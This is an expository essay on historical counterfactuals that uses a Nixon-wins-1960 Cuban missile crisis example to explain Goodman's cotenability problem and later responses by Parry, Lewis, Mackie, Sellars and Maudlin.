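# Cotenability and connecting principles in historical counterfactual arguments

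## The parts of a historical counterfactual

A historical counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some part of the past had been different. Historians have made such claims since Herodotus, who wrote that Persia would have conquered Greece if the Athenians had not beaten its forces at Salamis in 480 BCE. Levy (2015) gives modern examples in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*: there would have been no American Civil War without slavery, no First World War without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and no invasion of Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had been president. The "if" part of such a claim is its antecedent, and the "then" part is its consequent.

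The antecedent of a historical counterfactual never came true, so nobody can observe whether the consequent would have followed. People who make these claims can only argue for them, and they usually leave two parts of the argument unstated. The first is the relevant conditions, which are the facts about the period that they hold fixed. The second is a connecting principle, a general causal statement that links the antecedent to the consequent. A connecting principle may be false, or too vague to support any conclusion. A condition may fail to be cotenable with the antecedent, which means that the antecedent, had it been true, would have made the condition false.

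### Nixon and the missiles

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy considered bombing them but chose a naval blockade instead, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev removed the missiles. Kennedy had only narrowly beaten Richard Nixon in the 1960 election, so it is natural to wonder how Nixon would have handled the crisis. In *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) considers the claim that Nixon would have ordered an air strike on the missiles if he had won. The claim reads as follows once its unstated parts are filled in.

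- Antecedent: Nixon wins the presidential election of 1960.
- Relevant conditions: in October 1962 Fidel Castro's communist government still rules Cuba, and Soviet missiles are on the island. Nixon is more hawkish than Kennedy.
- Connecting principle: a more hawkish president, with nobody close to him arguing for restraint, will answer such a threat with force sooner than with a blockade.
- Consequent: Nixon orders an air strike.

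The phrase about restraint refers to Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, who argued against a strike and would not have been in Nixon's cabinet. McNamara's absence is a change that comes with the antecedent, not a fact held fixed. So anyone who reasons this way has let Nixon's victory change the cabinet while leaving Cuba exactly as it was.

The Miami Herald's *Let Exiles Raid, Invade If Needed, Nixon Tells U.S* (1963) reports that Nixon told a meeting of newspaper editors that the United States should do whatever was necessary to force the Soviets out of Cuba, including an invasion or a blockade if political and economic pressure failed. This gives some support to the premise that Nixon was a hawk on Cuba, but less than it seems to. Kennedy had chosen a blockade six months earlier, and a defeated candidate attacking the administration can be bolder than a president who has to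 give the order. The inference from "hawkish" to "air strike" still depends mostly on the connecting principle.

The larger problem is the Bay of Pigs invasion, eighteen months before the missile crisis. In April 1961, Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed there to overthrow Castro. Kennedy refused to send American forces to rescue the faltering invasion, and it collapsed. Lebow points out that the reasons to expect an air strike from Nixon in 1962 are also reasons to expect that he would have committed American forces in 1961. If those forces had toppled Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

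The evidence about Nixon is more direct here. In the newspaper column *These Days*, Chamberlain (1964) relayed Nixon's own account of the exile project, in which Nixon described himself as one of its strongest advocates inside the Eisenhower administration. Nixon had a motive to say so, because he was campaigning for the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, and was still answering Kennedy's old charge that the administration had been soft on Castro. Even allowing for that motive, the account ties him to the particular operation that Kennedy let fail, whereas the 1963 speech refers only in general terms to invasion or blockade.

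The argument requires that Castro would still have ruled Cuba in October 1962 if Nixon had won. It is not enough that "Nixon is president" and "Castro rules Cuba in October 1962" do not contradict each other. Nixon's hawkishness, which the argument needs in order to reach the air strike, might also have led him to remove Castro before the missiles arrived. If he is assumed to be less hawkish, so that he keeps American troops away from the Bay of Pigs, there is less reason to expect an air strike. A defender could propose a finer principle, such as that Nixon would have fought over Soviet missiles but not over a failing exile landing. That may be true, but it would need its own evidence.

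Lebow says only that Nixon "might well" have sent in American forces. Nixon could have hesitated, or the troops could have failed to dislodge Castro. The objection therefore leaves the air-strike claim without adequate support but does not prove it false. Castro's survival alone would not establish the claim either. According to Lebow, evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev years suggests that Khrushchev meant the missiles to deter an American invasion, and that he sent them secretly because he thought Kennedy resolute enough to stop the ships. With a different president and a different history at the Bay of Pigs, Khrushchev would have faced a different decision, and it is hard to say what he would have done.

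Putting Nixon in office requires an enabling counterfactual, a further change that brings the antecedent about, and this change can alter other conditions the argument depends on. Lebow suggests that a Nixon victory would have required significant changes in the political context at home and possibly abroad, which might in turn have affected American and Soviet policy. This looks overstated for an election so close. Chamberlain repeated Nixon's estimate that a shift of less than half a vote a precinct would have made him the winner, and so small a shift does not require a different Cold War. How Nixon wins still matters, because he inherits the world Kennedy inherited if a few stray votes decide the election, but not if a foreign crisis has frightened the voters.

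### Why historians cannot simply leave such claims alone

Historians cannot avoid counterfactuals by sticking to what happened, because they also want to explain why it happened. As Lebow puts it, to claim that x caused y is to assume that y would not have occurred without x, other things being equal. A historian who writes that Kennedy's caution prevented a war over Cuba is therefore also making a claim about what would have happened under a less cautious president, whether or not the historian mentions Nixon.

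Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, made this argument in 1905 against Eduard Meyer, a historian of antiquity. Meyer thought it idle to ask what would have happened if Bismarck had not decided on war in 1866. Weber replied that the question bears directly on how much causal importance to give Bismarck's decision. He also pointed out that Meyer had himself answered a question of the same kind. Two shots had set off the street fighting in Berlin in March 1848, and Meyer judged it historically irrelevant who fired them because he thought that, without the shots, any other accident would have started the fighting.

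*Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon 1991) makes the point in statistical terms. The "degrees of freedom" in a study are the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one. With one war and one suspected cause, the result is minus one, and the data cannot separate the suspected cause from everything else that was present at the time. The researcher has to add cases, which Fearon thinks can be done only by finding other actual wars and crises, some with the suspected cause and some without it, or by imagining the same case without the cause.

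An imagined case has no frequencies to count, so support for the counterfactual has to come from known facts about the period, combined with general principles that are credible independently of the hypothesis being tested. These are the relevant conditions and connecting principles of the Nixon example. Fearon argues that a causal explanation of a single event depends on them even when the historian never states a counterfactual.

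Historical actors also use counterfactuals. Kennedy believed that if he had taken a stronger stand at the Bay of Pigs or in Berlin, Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles, and this belief helped persuade him that he had to force their removal. Lebow regards the belief as mistaken. It belongs in any account of Kennedy's decision even if it was false, but a historian who wants to judge the decision must ask whether it was true.

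Causal statements and counterfactuals do not always imply each other. Pascal remarked that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Antony might not have been so infatuated and Western history might have taken another course. Even if the First World War would never have occurred in that other history, Fearon denies that the nose was a cause of the war. One might reserve the word "cause" for things that regularly produce effects of that type, or for things that made this outcome appreciably more likely than the many others that could have followed. Cleopatra's nose meets neither criterion. Levy notes that a statement that x is enough to bring about y has no specific implication for what happens without x, since something else may bring about y. Levy therefore says that "nearly all" causal statements, rather than all of them, imply a counterfactual.

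### The case against might-have-beens

Many historians have rejected counterfactual arguments. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott, whom Levy quotes, called counterfactual history "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history". He thought historians should ask only what the evidence obliges us to conclude took place. E. H. Carr, the historian of Soviet Russia, dismissed might-have-beens as parlour games. Levy summarizes the complaint associated with Carr as being that the choice of turning point is arbitrary, the story that follows is speculation, and the author tends to reach the conclusion that suits his politics. Seppälä (2012), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Explanation in Historiography*, sorts the objections into four kinds: metaphysical objections about whether the past could have gone otherwise at all, and objections about meaning, evidence, and what sort of discipline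 history is.

Carr is the easier of the two to answer because he did not follow his own advice. Lebow observes that Carr, in his history of the Soviet Union, argued that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. Carr also said that the study of history is a study of causes, and it is hard to see how he could study causes without using any counterfactuals.

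Oakeshott's position is harder to refute. A historian can consistently do without counterfactuals by reporting only what the evidence shows happened, without ranking causes or asking what a decision changed. But a history written this way leaves out most of what readers go to history for.

Carr's worry about self-serving stories still holds despite the charge of inconsistency. Levy concedes that scholars who stress chance and those who stress deep structural forces often draw opposite conclusions from counterfactuals about the same episode. The case of Nixon and Cuba could easily produce the same disagreement. An author who holds communist Cuba fixed can conclude that if Nixon had been elected, the United States would have bombed the Soviet missiles, while one who lets Cuba change can conclude that the missile crisis might never have happened. If authors may choose freely which facts to hold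 fixed, Carr is right and the exercise is worth very little.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about a counterfactual often make no progress because the two sides are answering different questions. One side is asking whether the antecedent could have happened, while the other may be asking whether the remaining facts would have stayed the same, or whether the outcome follows even if they did.

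Levy uses the case of Al Gore to separate the beginning of this chain from its end. Gore would have won the American presidential election of 2000 if a few disputed ballots in Florida had gone differently. That makes a Gore presidency easy to imagine, but it is not evidence about what he would have done in office, including whether he would have stayed out of Iraq. The political scientist Frank Harvey has argued at length that Gore would probably have gone to war as well.

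Scholars overlook the middle question more often, and Fearon describes a typical example. A scholar who compares countries proposes that some factor caused an outcome in country X. A specialist on country X objects that, given its history and culture, the factor could not have been different. Fearon thinks this objection is irrelevant, because something that was bound to happen can still cause what comes next. To raise a relevant objection, the specialist would have to identify something else that would have changed along with the factor, and show that this further change would have affected the outcome.

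Fearon's example of an objection in the right form concerns the origins of the First World War. Stephen Van Evera argued that European leaders in 1914 greatly overestimated the advantage of attacking first, and that without this "cult of the offensive" the July crisis would probably have remained a small Balkan quarrel. Scott Sagan answered that purely defensive armies might have left the great powers unable to make credible threats to protect their allies, which could have led to war in another way. Sagan was disputing the assumption that a Europe without the cult would have been the same in every other respect that mattered, so his objection would have force even if everyone agreed that the leaders could have believed otherwise.

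In the Nixon example, hardly anyone would dispute that he could have won in 1960, and an air strike is a reasonable guess if he had faced Soviet missiles in Cuba as president. The claim fails at the assumption that he would have faced them, which a reader can miss because the antecedent is so easy to grant.

A historical counterfactual must meet two requirements. First, the outcome must follow from the antecedent, together with the stated facts and some causal generalizations that we have independent reason to accept. Second, the stated facts must be ones that would still have held if the antecedent had been true. Fearon takes both requirements from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who named the second cotenability and defined it formally. In Fearon's version, only differences that bear on the outcome count against a claim. If Nixon had been president, he would have appointed different people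 to hundreds of posts, but a critic who objects on this basis must say which appointment would have changed what happened to the missiles.

Fearon expects small causes, such as a particular policy decision, to meet the demand more often than large ones such as nationalism, and he advises supposing as few changes to the actual world as possible. The advice is sensible, but the Nixon case shows that a small initial change may still lead to large differences later. A Nixon victory requires only a tiny change in the vote, but it puts a different man in office for the twenty-one months before the missiles are discovered, a period that includes the Bay of Pigs invasion in its third month.

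## Goodman's definition of cotenability and its circularity

Nelson Goodman read a paper on counterfactuals in New York in 1946 and published it as *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (Goodman 1947). According to Dohrn (2020), in *Counterfactual Conditionals*, he came to the subject through the philosophy of science, because natural laws, dispositions and causes all seemed to depend on claims about what would have happened. So he wrote about matches and radiators rather than elections. These examples are useful here because everybody knows what a dry match does when someone scratches it. If a rule gives the wrong answer about a match, we can see that the rule is bad without first agreeing about Nixon's character.

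The material conditional of elementary logic is true whenever its "if" part is false or its "then" part is true. This makes it useless for analyzing counterfactuals. Dohrn applies it to a piece of butter that has never left the refrigerator. On this reading, "If the butter had been heated to 150°, it would have melted" is true because nobody heated the butter, and "If the butter had been heated to 150°, it would not have melted" is true for the same reason.

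Goodman concluded that a counterfactual asserts a connection between its antecedent and consequent, and that this connection is seldom a matter of logic alone. "If that match had been scratched, it would have lighted" depends on the match being dry and well made, on enough oxygen being present, and on a law about such matches. This left him with two problems. The first was to say what distinguishes a law from an accidental generalization like "all the coins in my pocket are silver". The second, which he called the problem of relevant conditions, was to say which true statements we may combine with the antecedent.

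This second problem involves the antecedent (A), the consequent (C), and the set of statements that describe the relevant conditions (S). Someone who asserts a counterfactual is committed to S being true, not just to the claim that C would follow if S were true.

### The rules that failed

S cannot include every true statement. A is false, so its denial is true and would be in S. Combining A with S would then produce a contradiction, such as "the match was scratched" and "the match was not scratched". In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so every counterfactual would be true.

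Suppose we exclude from S only the statements that logically contradict A. Goodman's counterexample is "If that radiator had frozen, it would have broken", said of a radiator whose temperature never fell below 33°F. Water freezes at 32°F, so the temperature record is physically incompatible with the radiator's having frozen. But the two don't logically contradict each other, so the record stays in S. Since no radiator freezes without falling below 33°F, it is vacuously true that all radiators that do so break, and also that all of them fail to break. We can therefore infer both that the radiator would have broken and that it would not have.

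Goodman considered banning generalizations about things that do not exist, but such a ban is easy to get around. "Everything that is either such a radiator or a soap bubble breaks" is about something that exists, namely soap bubbles, and it causes the same problem.

So each statement in S must be compatible with A under the laws of nature as well as under logic. This rule fails in the case of Jones, who is in neither of the Carolinas. The antecedent "Jones is in Carolina" is individually compatible with "Jones is not in South Carolina", with "Jones is not in North Carolina", and with the statement that the two states together make up Carolina. But all four statements together are contradictory.

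Historical arguments can go wrong in the same way. A Nixon victory in 1960 is compatible with each of these claims: Nixon was a hawk, the principle that a hawk would have sent American forces to the Bay of Pigs, the judgement that those forces would have toppled Castro, and the fact that Castro ruled Cuba in October 1962. The victory is not compatible with all four together, so checking the background facts one at a time will never reveal the problem.

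The obvious correction is to require that A and S be compatible, and to call a counterfactual true if some such S leads by law to C. The Jones example defeats this as well. If S contains "Jones is not in South Carolina", he would be in North Carolina, and if S instead contains "Jones is not in North Carolina", he would be in South Carolina. Both sets of facts are true and compatible with the antecedent, yet he cannot be in both states.

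Goodman therefore made the rule two-sided. Some S must lead from A to C, and there must be no rival set S′ that leads from A to the opposite of C. Neither sentence about Jones now qualifies, which seems right if we know nothing else about him. But the rule as it stands rejects nearly everything. The match did not in fact light, and "the match did not light" is compatible with its having been scratched. Anyone can use that statement as S′ and "derive" that a scratched match would not have lit. Goodman's answer was that S and S′ must be neutral, in the sense that neither may settle by itself whether C is true. The rule then has two parts:

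- There is a set S of true statements that is neutral about C, is compatible with A, and together with A leads by law to C.
- There is no set S′ that is neutral about C, is compatible with A, and together with A leads by law to the opposite of C.

### The match that would have been wet

Goodman immediately found a case that this rule gets wrong. Most people would accept that the match would have lighted if it had been scratched, but they would reject the sentence "If the match had been scratched, it would not have been dry."

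The unwanted sentence can be derived by including in S that the match did not light, that it was well made, and that there was enough oxygen. These statements are all true and compatible with the match's having been scratched, and none of them specifies whether it was dry. But if a well-made match is scratched in enough oxygen and does not light, it must have been damp. This follows from the accepted law that such a match lights when scratched if it is dry. Goodman could see no suitable S′ that led to the opposite conclusion, so the sentence is true under the rule.

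The problem comes from the statement that the match did not light. This statement is true and compatible with the match being scratched, since matches sometimes fail, but it would have been false if somebody had scratched the match. Goodman therefore added a stronger requirement than compatibility, which he called cotenability. S is cotenable with A if it is not the case that S would be false if A were true. "The match was dry" meets this requirement because scratching a match does not wet it, but "the match did not light" does not.

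The premise that Castro ruled Cuba in October 1962 is suspect in the same way, since it may have been true only because Kennedy was president when the exiles landed.

### The circle

The definition of cotenability contains a counterfactual. To decide whether S is cotenable with A, we have to know whether S would have been false if A had been true. Goodman's rule for deciding that requires another set of conditions, which must also be cotenable with A, and so on. He saw that this led to either an infinite regress or a circle, and wrote that "I do not at present see any way of meeting the difficulty".

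In the match example, the definition becomes circular after two steps. We want to show that the match would have lit if scratched, and our S includes its dryness. To show that dryness is cotenable with scratching, we must show that "if the match had been scratched, it would not have been dry" is false. That depends on whether we can use "the match did not light" to support this counterfactual, which depends on whether "the match did not light" is cotenable with scratching. It is cotenable unless the match would have lit if scratched, which is the claim we set out to show.

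Two opposite sets of answers are each consistent and fit the definition equally well. If we say that the match would have lit, then its dryness is cotenable with the scratching and its failure to light is not. If we say instead that the match would have been damp, then its failure to light is cotenable with the scratching and its dryness is not. We reject the second set because of what we already know about matches, and that knowledge does not come from the definition.

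We have no such knowledge about Cuba. Suppose two authors agree that a hawkish president would have sent American forces to the Bay of Pigs and that those forces would have removed Castro. One holds Nixon's hawkishness fixed and concludes that Castro would have been gone by October 1962. The other holds Castro's rule fixed and reasons backward to the conclusion that Nixon would have been less hawkish in office than he sounded. Each can say that the other's fixed fact is not cotenable with a Nixon victory, and Goodman's definition gives them no way to decide who is right.

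Chateaubriand (2011), in *Goodman and Parry on Counterfactuals*, shows how directly circular Goodman's definition of cotenability is. Under that definition, "if A had been true, C would have been true" holds exactly when the negation of C is not cotenable with A. To say in general which statements are cotenable, we would therefore already have to know which counterfactuals are true.

The circularity defeats an attempt to explain counterfactuals to someone who does not already accept any. Historians do accept some, so they can still ask whether Castro would have survived a Nixon presidency and look for evidence. But the answer will be another historical counterfactual that depends on further conditions, such as the strength of the forces Nixon would have sent, and it may be no easier to judge than the claim about the air strike.

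Some philosophers think Goodman made a mistake before the circularity arose. Gleb (1977), in *Counterfactuals and cotenability*, accepts that the cotenability condition is viciously circular but argues that Goodman's examples raise two separate problems, neither of which requires the condition. Dohrn suspects the mistake was treating a counterfactual as a kind of entailment from the antecedent and background conditions to the consequent.

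### Parry's objection

Ten years after Goodman's article appeared, William Parry argued that the two-sided rule failed even before cotenability was added. His objection again uses the material conditional, in the statement "either the match was not scratched or it lit". This statement is true because the match was not scratched. It is neutral about whether the match lit, it is compatible with the scratching, and together with the scratching it implies that the match lit. It therefore meets every requirement on S.

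"Either the match was not scratched or it did not light" is true for the same reason, and it meets every requirement on S′. There is always a rival set, so the second part of the rule always fails, and no counterfactual is true under the rule. "Either Nixon lost in 1960 or he bombed the missiles" is likewise a true statement about American history. Nobody would accept it as evidence about what Nixon would have done, but the rule does not exclude it.

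Chateaubriand works out more exactly which few counterfactuals survive. They are those in which A alone leads by law to C and those in which C alone leads by law to A. The second group is a problem because most counterfactuals of that kind are false. If we count it as true by definition that anyone in South Carolina is in Carolina, then "if Jones were in Carolina, he would be in South Carolina" is true under the rule, and so is the same sentence about North Carolina. Any fact that, together with Jones's being in Carolina, would rule out his being in South Carolina also rules it out by itself, so it is not neutral and cannot serve as S′. The neutrality requirement therefore readmits the pair of sentences that the two-sided rule was meant to exclude.

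Goodman accepted the objection and replied in the same year by requiring that neither S nor S′ follow by law from the falsity of A. This excludes Parry's statements, since "either the match was not scratched or it lit" follows from "the match was not scratched".

Chateaubriand shows that the repair does not work by adding an irrelevant truth to Parry's statement, for example that Socrates died in 399 BC. The result is "either the match was not scratched or it lit, and Socrates died in 399 BC". This does not follow from the match's not having been scratched, because the date of Socrates' death cannot be inferred from facts about a match. The new statement therefore satisfies Goodman's new condition, and it can do everything that Parry's original statement did. The same addition restores the rival statement, so Parry's objection to the rule applies again. Chateaubriand also tries forbidding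 S to yield C by pure logic, but finds that a more elaborate statement gets around that too.

Wolfgang Heydrich, in a chapter of Ernst, Steinbrenner and Scholz (2009), *From Logic to Art*, points out that Parry's argument relies on an assumption Goodman shared, that a contradiction leads by law to every statement. Giving up that assumption is one way to resist the argument altogether, and Heydrich builds a different logic without it. He concedes that this does not fully solve the puzzle about Jones.

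Parry's own proposal was to drop the second part of the rule and choose S more carefully. He argued that when we say "if Jones were in Carolina", we set aside where Jones actually is and leave other things as they are, so S must contain nothing about his actual location. Goodman replied that this was too narrow, because it covered only counterfactuals about location, and too vague, because of the "extreme fuzziness" of the word "about".

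Parry also offered a formal version of his condition, but Goodman found a way around it. Suppose Jones is in South Dakota. It is then true that he is in a state north of South Carolina, which, if he were also in Carolina, would put him in North Carolina. It is also true that he is in a state with "South" in its name, which would put him in South Carolina. Both statements pass Parry's formal test even though they plainly carry information about where Jones is, so the test lets back in what Goodman called "gate-crashers".

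Chateaubriand thinks that Parry's informal idea survives this, and I find it hard to disagree with him about what Goodman's rule was missing.

The rule does not distinguish facts that are legitimate evidence of where Jones would be from facts that are merely about where he is not. If Jones lives in North Carolina near the Virginia border and is at work in Virginia, it may well be true that he would be in North Carolina if he were in Carolina. His home address is evidence for this conclusion, while his absence from South Carolina leads to the same conclusion without being evidence for it.

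### "Would" and "might"

Goodman's test of cotenability would be too weak even if we could apply it without circularity. Chateaubriand shows this with Jones again, assuming that we know nothing about his habits, so that neither "If Jones were in Carolina, he would be in South Carolina" nor the same sentence about North Carolina is true. By Goodman's definition, "Jones is not in South Carolina" fails to be cotenable with his being in Carolina only if the first of these sentences is true. Since it is not, the statement is cotenable and we may put it into S. It then follows that Jones would be in North Carolina if he were in Carolina. The same reasoning about "Jones is not in North Carolina" leads to the conclusion that he would be in South Carolina.

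"S would still be true" is a stronger claim than "it is not the case that S would be false", and it is a mistake to treat them as equivalent. If I say that you would have gone to the party even if I had stayed at home, I am denying that you might have stayed at home too, not only that you would have stayed at home.

This matters for the Nixon example. Lebow claims only that Nixon "might well" have sent American forces to the Bay of Pigs. If that is the most anyone can say, then it is not true that Castro would have fallen under Nixon. Read literally, Goodman's definition then makes Castro's rule in October 1962 cotenable with a Nixon victory, and the air-strike argument would pass. But a historian who relies on Castro being in power needs to show that he would still have been in power, and a serious chance that he would not have been undermines the argument. Historical arguments therefore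 need Fearon's version of the requirement, that the stated facts would still have held.

### New York and Georgia

Some disagreements about what to hold fixed have nothing to do with evidence. Goodman observed that people would normally accept both of these sentences:

- If New York City were in Georgia, it would be in the South.
- If Georgia included New York City, then Georgia would not be entirely in the South.

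The antecedents "New York City is in Georgia" and "Georgia includes New York City" are logically equivalent, yet we picture the city moving south when we read the first and the state stretching north when we read the second. Goodman's explanation was that the word order indicates which boundaries to hold fixed. Without such a cue, we would not know which consequent to attach.

McHugh (2026), in *Change the Subject*, finds the same contrast throughout ordinary language. Suppose Alice is 25, Bob is 15, and a bar admits only people over 21. "If Alice were younger than Bob, they could both enter the bar" sounds false, but "if Bob were older than Alice, they could both enter the bar" sounds true, even though the two antecedents are equivalent. In general, we let the subject of the antecedent vary and hold the object fixed, but some antecedents don't allow this. If Anand had beaten Polgár at chess,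 Polgár would have lost, whichever player we mention first.

Causal claims show the contrast too. In McHugh's example, it sounds right to say that New York City grows bad peaches because it is not in Georgia, but wrong to say that it does so because Georgia does not include it. So even historians who never write "if" can choose what to hold fixed by how they phrase a cause.

The antecedents "if Kennedy had been at least as hawkish as Nixon" and "if Nixon had been no more hawkish than Kennedy" are equivalent. But on hearing the first we imagine a more aggressive president during the missile crisis, while on hearing the second we imagine a milder Nixon, still a private citizen in California, and the same crisis.

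The speaker's choice has limits. Once we have agreed to leave Georgia's borders where they are, we cannot choose whether a city inside them is in the South. A writer can also ask what Nixon would have done if he had been president in October 1962 and faced the same missiles in Cuba. Castro's survival is then part of the antecedent, so the writer does not have to show that it is cotenable with a Nixon victory. The answer may tell us something about Nixon, but not what would have happened if he had won the 1960 election.

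## Attempts to say what is held fixed without circularity

Goodman could not say which facts survive a supposed change without relying on further counterfactuals. Later philosophers tried to identify these facts using ordinary reasoning about evidence, the similarity of possible worlds, the laws of nature, or causal structure. Any such proposal has to handle Goodman's example of a dry match that was never scratched. When we suppose that it was scratched, we should be able to keep the fact that it was dry but not the fact that it did not light.

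### Acting on a thing

Wilfrid Sellars replied to Goodman in *Counterfactuals, Dispositions, and the Causal Modalities* (1958). Goodman's rule treats "the match was scratched", "the match was dry" and "the match did not light" as three statements of the same kind. Sellars thought that our everyday generalizations have more structure, because they describe what happens to a thing of a certain kind when somebody does something to it in certain circumstances. Scratching is something we do to a match, its dryness and the oxygen around it are the circumstances, and its lighting is the result.

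This distinction blocks the derivation that troubled Goodman. If someone scratches a well-made match in enough oxygen and it does not light, it must be damp. But dampness is not a result of scratching, and failing to light is not a circumstance in which we scratch a match. The generalization helps us work out what was wrong with a match that failed, rather than describing what scratching does to matches.

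Sellars's distinction depends on causal knowledge, because we can sort the facts this way only if we already know that scratching causes fire and does not cause damp. The distinction also depends on when the imagined change happens. Castro's rule over Cuba is a standing circumstance if we imagine replacing the president in October 1962, but if we change the election of 1960, his rule in 1962 comes after the change and may have been affected by it.

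### Learning and supposing

The philosopher J. L. Mackie regarded a counterfactual as an abbreviated argument, which, as Djordjevic (2005) explains in the doctoral thesis *Counterfactuals*, makes it valid or invalid rather than true or false. Mackie thought that people choose the extra premises by ordinary inductive reasoning. If you discovered that the antecedent was true, you would revise your beliefs to fit, and the beliefs you would keep are the ones you regard as cotenable with it. People routinely revise their beliefs this way, so the problem of choosing the premises would need no special solution.

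David Lewis objected to this in *Counterfactuals* (1973), arguing that learning something and supposing it can leave different beliefs in place. If we learned that Lee Harvey Oswald did not kill President Kennedy, we would still believe that Kennedy was killed, so we would conclude that somebody else did it. But when we ask what would have happened if Oswald had not killed him, we give up the belief that Kennedy was killed. *The Method of Thought Experiments* (2024) takes Lewis's passage as its starting point.

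The match example shows the same difference. If you see an unburnt match and learn that somebody scratched it a minute ago in plenty of oxygen, you conclude that it was damp. That inference is sensible, but it leads to the counterfactual Goodman wanted to exclude, that the match would not have been dry if somebody had scratched it.

Mackie's method would have historians hold fixed whichever facts are best documented. Few facts about Cuba are more certain than that Castro ruled it in October 1962. A historian who discovered that Nixon had really won in 1960 would still believe that Castro ruled Cuba in October 1962, and would infer that Nixon had abandoned the exiles or that his troops had failed. But our certainty that Castro survived under Kennedy is no evidence that he would have survived under Nixon.

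A defender of Mackie could say that we should add the antecedent to our beliefs as a supposition, not as news. Lewis agreed but thought this unhelpful, because he took such supposing to be just deciding which counterfactuals with that antecedent we believe.

*The Method of Thought Experiments* disagrees with him about this. If we suppose that Caesar owned guns, Saturn is still a planet, yet nobody would accept that if Caesar had owned guns, Saturn would have been a planet. Accepting a counterfactual therefore requires more than finding that the consequent holds when we suppose the antecedent. The antecedent must also be relevant to the consequent.

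The paper describes the supposing step with a procedure called imaging, which Lewis introduced in 1976. Suppose there are three ways the world might be, each with a probability of one third, and the antecedent is true in two of them. If we learn that the antecedent is true, we discard the possibility in which it is false and give each of the others a probability of one half. If we use imaging, we transfer all of the discarded possibility's probability to whichever remaining possibility is closer to it, so the probabilities become two thirds and one third. Peter Gärdenfors proved that the learning procedure preserves everything we were certain of that is compatible with the antecedent, while imaging may not. Imaging therefore allows us to stop being certain that Kennedy was killed. But to use it we must already know which possibilities are closest to which, so we still need an account of similarity.

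### Similar worlds

Lewis's theory ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone, by how similar they are to the actual world. Roughly, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the most similar worlds where its antecedent holds. He defined cotenability with the same ranking. A condition B is cotenable with an antecedent A if at least one of the following is true:

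- B holds in every possible world.
- Some world where A is true is more similar to the actual world than any world where B is false.

Lewis could then keep the form of Goodman's theory without using a counterfactual in the definition. A counterfactual is true when its antecedent, together with finitely many premises cotenable with it, logically implies its consequent.

This definition deals with some of the cases that defeated Goodman. Suppose the most similar worlds where Jones is in Carolina include some where he is in North Carolina and others, equally similar, where he is in South Carolina. Then no world where he is in Carolina is more similar to ours than every world where he is in South Carolina. "Jones is not in South Carolina" is therefore not cotenable with his being in Carolina, and neither is "Jones is not in North Carolina". Goodman's weaker definition allowed both statements.

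Parry's statement "either the match was not scratched or it lit" is also harmless under Lewis's definition. Lewis accepts it as a premise if the scratched match lights in the most similar worlds, but then the competing statement, "either the match was not scratched or it did not light", is not cotenable. Lewis uses statements of this kind to prove that his definition agrees with the rest of his theory, since whenever a counterfactual with a possible antecedent is true, the corresponding either-or statement is cotenable with the antecedent, and the two together imply the consequent.

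Djordjevic found a case that Lewis's definition gets wrong. Somebody stands knee-deep in water holding a dry, well-made match, with plenty of oxygen around. The nearest matchbox is miles away, so there is nothing suitable to scratch the match on. The match would light if scratched, partly because it is dry. But dipping it in the water would depart less from what actually happened than having a matchbox appear. Some worlds where the match is wet are therefore more similar to ours than any world where somebody scratches it, so by Lewis's definition its dryness is not cotenable with the scratching.

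The same thing could happen in a historical argument. American aircraft needed clear skies to photograph the missile sites in Cuba. If a cloudy day is a smaller departure from history than a different president, then under Lewis's definition we cannot combine the clear skies with a Nixon victory, even though a Nixon victory gives us no reason to expect clouds.

Lewis's theory can still count "it would have lit" as true, and Parry's either-or statement can still serve as a premise. Djordjevic objects that this does not explain why the match would have lit, because an explanation should mention that the match was dry.

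An obvious repair is to ask only whether the match is dry in the most similar worlds where somebody scratches it, and to ignore wet matches in closer worlds. This amounts to asking whether the match would still have been dry if somebody had scratched it, which is what historical arguments require. Djordjevic replies that nothing in Lewis's theory guarantees that the match is dry in the most similar worlds where it is scratched. This reply is less convincing than the counterexample, because a world where somebody finds a matchbox and wets the match seems to differ from ours more than a world where somebody only finds a matchbox. The counterexample defeats Lewis's definition of cotenability, but it does not show that his theory is wrong about the match.

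Djordjevic draws the stronger conclusion, here and in *Similarity and cotenability* (2013), that the problem is using a single ranking of worlds for every counterfactual. A ranking that suits the question about scratching the match may not suit the one about dipping it in water.

The source of the ranking is also unclear. Bennett notes in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* that Lewis's 1973 theory relied on the everyday notion of overall similarity that we apply to faces and towns, and did not mention physical law. But everyday similarity does not determine whether a world with a dry match and a flame is closer to ours than a world with a damp match and no flame. If we decide this by asking what would have happened to the match, we run into Goodman's circularity again.

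Djordjevic quotes Dorothy Edgington's contrast between Lewis, who wanted an analysis that did not presuppose counterfactuals, and Robert Stalnaker, who proposed a similar theory but did not expect it to meet this condition. Similarity theories have still been very successful. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek observes that philosophers agree on them unusually widely, but argues that they are mistaken.

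### A moment and the laws of nature

The atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima would not have gone off if it had contained titanium instead of uranium. Tim Maudlin points out in *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals, and Explanations* that a world where the titanium bomb exploded anyway would resemble ours in far more details than one where it failed to explode. Lewis later gave laws a high priority in his ranking, but allowed small miracles to bring about the antecedent. Maudlin thinks it is better to use the laws directly, without appealing to overall similarity.

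Maudlin's method has three steps. We choose a moment, here about when the plane released the bomb. We change the state of the world at that moment to match the antecedent, replacing the uranium with titanium and leaving everything else alone. Then we let the laws of nature determine what happens next. For the match, we choose a moment just before the scratching, set the match moving against the box, and leave it dry. Under the laws, the match then lights. "The match did not light" describes a later time, so we never have to decide whether to hold it fixed.

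The method takes the laws as given. Maudlin writes, "My analysis of laws is no analysis at all." Because the method does not define laws in terms of counterfactuals, it avoids the circularity for anyone willing to accept laws as basic.

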